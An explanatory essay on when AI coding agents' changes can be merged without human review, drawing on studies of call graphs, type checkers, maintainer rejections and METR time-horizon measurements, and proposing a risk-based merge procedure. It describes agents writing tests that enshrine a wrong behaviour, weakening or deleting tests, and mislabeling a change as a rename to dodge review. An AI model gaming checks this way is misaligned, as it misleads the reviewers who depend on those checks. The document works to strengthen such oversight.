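Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski show that a tool that relies on an incomplete call graph can wrongly classify functions as unreachable, meaning that nothing could ever call them. They used the analyser Joern on asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions. Joern's call graph showed 123 of the program's 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those executed when the researchers ran the program. In a second program, Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions executed.

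A few missing links made many functions look unreachable, because everything below a missing call also looks unreachable. Adding four links to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Of the 90 recorded calls that the two graphs lacked, only one named its function directly. Most of the others depended on a value, such as a class stored in a list, or didn't appear in the code as ordinary calls, as when Python runs a function because the code reads a property.

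These two programs are extreme cases, since the researchers chose ones where Joern disagreed with a graph built by hand. A type checker in a strictly typed TypeScript project should also miss far less. Still, the result is a reason not to let an agent delete code or skip a security warning only because a graph shows no callers. In asciinema, all five security warnings that the tool had marked unreachable were in functions that ran.

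Language models might not fill these gaps by reading the code. *Advances in Python Call-Graph Construction and Type Inference* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested 24 of them on small programs and found that they inferred types well but built worse call graphs than traditional analysers. Some of the models date from 2024, so today's best ones may do better.

### Whether agents use the facts

Agents that can choose their own tools mostly ignore language servers, as Xu's search tests showed, and many skip the type checker too. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the software around the agent can run the checks itself and prevent the agent from finishing while errors remain.

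A fixed requirement may also compensate for agents that don't look further when a change is more complicated. Mehtiyev and Assunção measured how many steps each agent took before its first edit. One agent with Claude 3 Opus started editing at once on every kind of task, while another with Claude 4 Sonnet waited about nine steps whether the fix was small or large. Agents that waited longer solved more tasks, although this is partly because better models also tend to wait. Since an agent may not adjust to the change itself, the team's software should decide which checks are needed.

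Using facts from type checkers and static analysis doesn't guarantee a large gain. CodeAnchor's call links raised success at finding the right functions by only one or two points, and type checkers brought no measurable gain in Evil Martians' Rails tests.

### Code that passes the type checker but is wrong

Suppose a supplier's list contains an item with the price "call us". The function `parsePrice` returns `null`, and `lineTotal` has to do something with it. Each of these repairs can satisfy the type checker:

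| Repair | What happens to the customer |
|---|---|
| Replace `null` with 0 | Gets the item for free |
| Throw an error | Can't complete the order |
| Return `null` and have the page leave the item out | Can order everything else |

The type requires the agent to handle a missing price, but doesn't specify how the shop wants it handled. A narrower type or a custom rule can forbid treating a missing price as zero, but only after someone has decided that zero is wrong.

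Tests have the same limit if the agent writes them. An agent that chose zero might add this one:

```ts
test("an unreadable price counts as zero", () => {
  expect(lineTotal("call us", 2)).toBe(0);
});
```

The code compiles and every test passes, but the shop charges nothing for the item. The test helps only if a reader notices that its title describes a mistake.

The information needed to make the choice is often outside the code. It may be in a contract with the supplier, or only the shop owner may know it. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the developer ezyang makes the broader point that a senior engineer who joins a large project first reads documents, talks to people and learns what the project needs, including things nobody asked for. An agent could do some of this if it had access to those people and documents, but a better call graph wouldn't help.

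Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a crash that occurred when a developer ran Vendetect, the security firm's tool for finding copied code. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself, because Python programs can crash when such calls go too deep, and submitted a long rewrite. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced its results. The actual cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's Mac treated as the same name. The original function was safe because its input never made it call itself more than a few times.

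The tool's existing tests failed on Claude's version, so a rule requiring passing tests would have blocked this merge. The rule would not have revealed the actual problem, which a reviewer found by restoring the old code and reproducing the crash.

### What maintainers reject

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether passing tests is enough for maintainers to accept a change. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes by agents, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

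The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Because maintainers disagree with one another, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this correction, roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests wouldn't have been merged. On average, the adjusted share of issues with an acceptable fix was 24 percentage points lower than the share with a fix that passed the tests.

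The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: some didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Newer Claude models' changes failed the tests less often and more often had only quality problems. GPT-5 did worse than these models on quality.

The study probably understates what current agents can do. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had no instructions about each project's standards and no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the quality problems.

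#### Rejections in real projects

Records from GitHub give a different picture, because there the maintainers decide about real contributions. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, collected 9,799 pull requests by agents that had at least one human comment. Projects had merged 63% of them. The researchers then read a sample of 353 rejected ones:

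| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent's change visibly failed, for example in a test | 35.7% |
| The workflow, such as a duplicate or an inactive request | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

Of 364 merged requests from coding agents, 79.1% had no visible revision. This suggests that agents' work is often acceptable as it stands. But someone still had to tell these requests apart from the ones the project rejected, so the figure doesn't show that review was unnecessary. A merged change can also contain a fault that the reviewer missed.

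*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests differently but also found that the stated problem was often not the code. Reviewers had abandoned 38% of the requests, 23% duplicated other work, and 22% had faults in the code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) adds cases where the agent lacked access to private data or another repository that the task required.

#### What a static check could catch

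Sorting the reasons from these studies and the failure analyses shows how much of the reviewer's work a static check could take over:

| Problem with the change | Could a static check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The code doesn't build or uses something that doesn't exist | Yes, in well-typed code |
| The code breaks the project's formatting or naming rules | Yes, once someone has written the rules down |
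| The change breaks other code | Only if it causes an error the checker can detect |
| The code is verbose or repeats an existing function | Sometimes |
| The fix treats a symptom in the wrong part of the program | No |
| The agent forgot or misunderstood a requirement | No |
| The project doesn't want the change or already has it | No |
| The task depends on data the agent can't see | No |

*BC-Bench* allows a rough estimate of the first row. Of the 176 failed attempts, ten didn't build and eight more used the wrong language construct or library function, which together make up about 10% of the failures. Better facts might also have helped with the 29.5% that edited the wrong files, but checking the finished code would not have revealed that mistake if the code was well typed.

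### How far autonomy has come by late 2026

Agents can now work alone for much longer than those in most of these studies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it succeeds at half the time. In METR's original measurements, time horizons doubled about every four months. The new measurements add much longer tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks is still exponential.

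A 50% success rate is far too low to merge changes without review, unless the checks can identify the failures. The tasks also favour agents, because a program can check the answers. Newsroom America reports weaker results where success depends on judgement. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

The same difference appears in METR's reviews of Anthropic's models. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

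#### The laboratories' own data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal information. Its central estimate, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

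Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that agents are less reliable in everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside each company with the length predicted from benchmark scores. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because the predictions are extrapolated from a general capability index, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a team that plans to merge changes without review.

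All these figures measure how much work AI does or how fast research moves. They don't include the share of changes a company merges unread or how many of those later cause problems, which a team would need to know to copy the practice.

#### Better models or better tools

Most of the progress seems to come from better models. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents that ran the same model in different software. The choice of software changed the solve rate by 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. Changing the model within a single agent, SWE-agent, changed the solve rate by up to 51.5 points.

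Some basic failures have also become less common as models improved. According to *RepoLaunch* (2026), 23.4% of GPT-4's failures in an early study were loops in which the agent kept making edits that caused errors. For the newer models it tested, the share was under 4%. But in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), running out of context was still Claude Sonnet 4's most common failure, at 35.6%.

This evidence about tools is indirect, because the agents differed in many ways besides their use of static analysis. It fits the small gains from CodeAnchor and the success of agents that only search text. But compilers and tests have probably contributed a great deal through training, because reinforcement learning has driven much of the improvement in coding and works best where a program can check the answer. A model trained with such checks may depend on them less while it works, but the team still needs them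 to decide what to merge.

### A merge procedure by risk

A sensible rule is to merge without reading the code only when the intended behaviour is settled, the checks can detect departures from it, and the team can easily undo a mistake. The following procedure applies that rule to the evidence above, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

Every change first has to pass a set of checks that the agent can't alter:

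- The type checker covers the whole project and reports no new errors.
- All existing tests pass, and the change doesn't delete or weaken any of them.
- The change adds no `any`, type assertion, non-null assertion or ignore comment, and leaves the checker's settings alone.

A person can approve an exception to the last two. The remaining checks depend on the kind of change:

| Change | Additional checks | What a person reads |
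|---|---|---|
| Mechanical rename | Repeat the rename and compare, then search for the old name | Only the places where the old name remains |
| Migration | Run the old and new versions on the same inputs, then release gradually | The translation rules, the known differences and a sample of the code |
| Change of behaviour | Tests based on examples that a person has approved | The intended behaviour and, where mistakes are costly, the code |

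#### A mechanical rename

An agent could avoid review by labeling any change a rename, so the software should verify the label. It can run the language server's rename command on the old code and compare the result with the agent's version. If the two are identical, the agent changed nothing else.

The software then searches all files for the old name. If the agent renamed `parsePrice` to `readPrice`, the type checker would pass, but the search would find call 5 and the string in `columns.json`. Someone would have to deal with both before the change could be merged. If the search finds nothing, the team can merge the change without reading the code, as long as no other program uses the old name.

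A search can't find a name that the program assembles from parts. If a project often builds names this way, either its tests need to run the calls that use them, or a person should review the rename.

#### A migration

A migration should leave behaviour unchanged, so the old program's outputs are the correct answers. The software can run both versions on recorded inputs and report every difference. This comparison is a stronger check than type checking, but it covers only the recorded inputs.

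In an example from Trail of Bits, three leading models translated a C function that adds one to an integer into Python, and all produced `return n + 1`. In C, the result is undefined when the integer is already the largest that fits, whereas Python produces a larger number. A recording that doesn't include that largest integer wouldn't show the difference. Most regressions in Bun's move to Rust were of this kind.

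A person should therefore read the translation rules and a list of such differences between the languages. Reading a random sample of files also helps but gives limited assurance. If a reader finds no fault in 60 files, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% (3/60) of all files contain a fault the reader would have noticed. In a project the size of Bun, 5% could still be 72 files.

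The new version should first serve a small share of users while the old one stays ready to take over. If the migration also changes stored data, going back may be impossible, so someone should read that part in full.

#### A change of behaviour

No collection of checks is enough here until a person has decided what the program should do. That person doesn't have to start with the code. For the shop, the owner could approve a few examples:

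| Price text | What should happen in the cart |
|---|---|
| "$4.50" | The item costs 4.50 |
| "$0.00" | The item is free |
| "$1,200.00" | The item costs 1,200 |
| "call us" | The order stops and the customer sees a message |

The software turns these examples into tests that the agent can't edit. These tests would reject `?? 0` and expose the older fault that turns "$1,200.00" into 1. The owner has to approve the examples because a model can leave out the case that matters, as it often did when it wrote specifications for real issues.

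A team might then merge a change that is easy to undo, such as new wording on the invoice preview, without reading the code. Someone should still read any change that affects payments, security, personal data or the deletion of records, since the examples may not include the case that goes wrong. The change to `parsePrice` affects payments, so a reviewer has to read the new function, the four repaired calls, call 5 and one line of configuration, which should take a few minutes.
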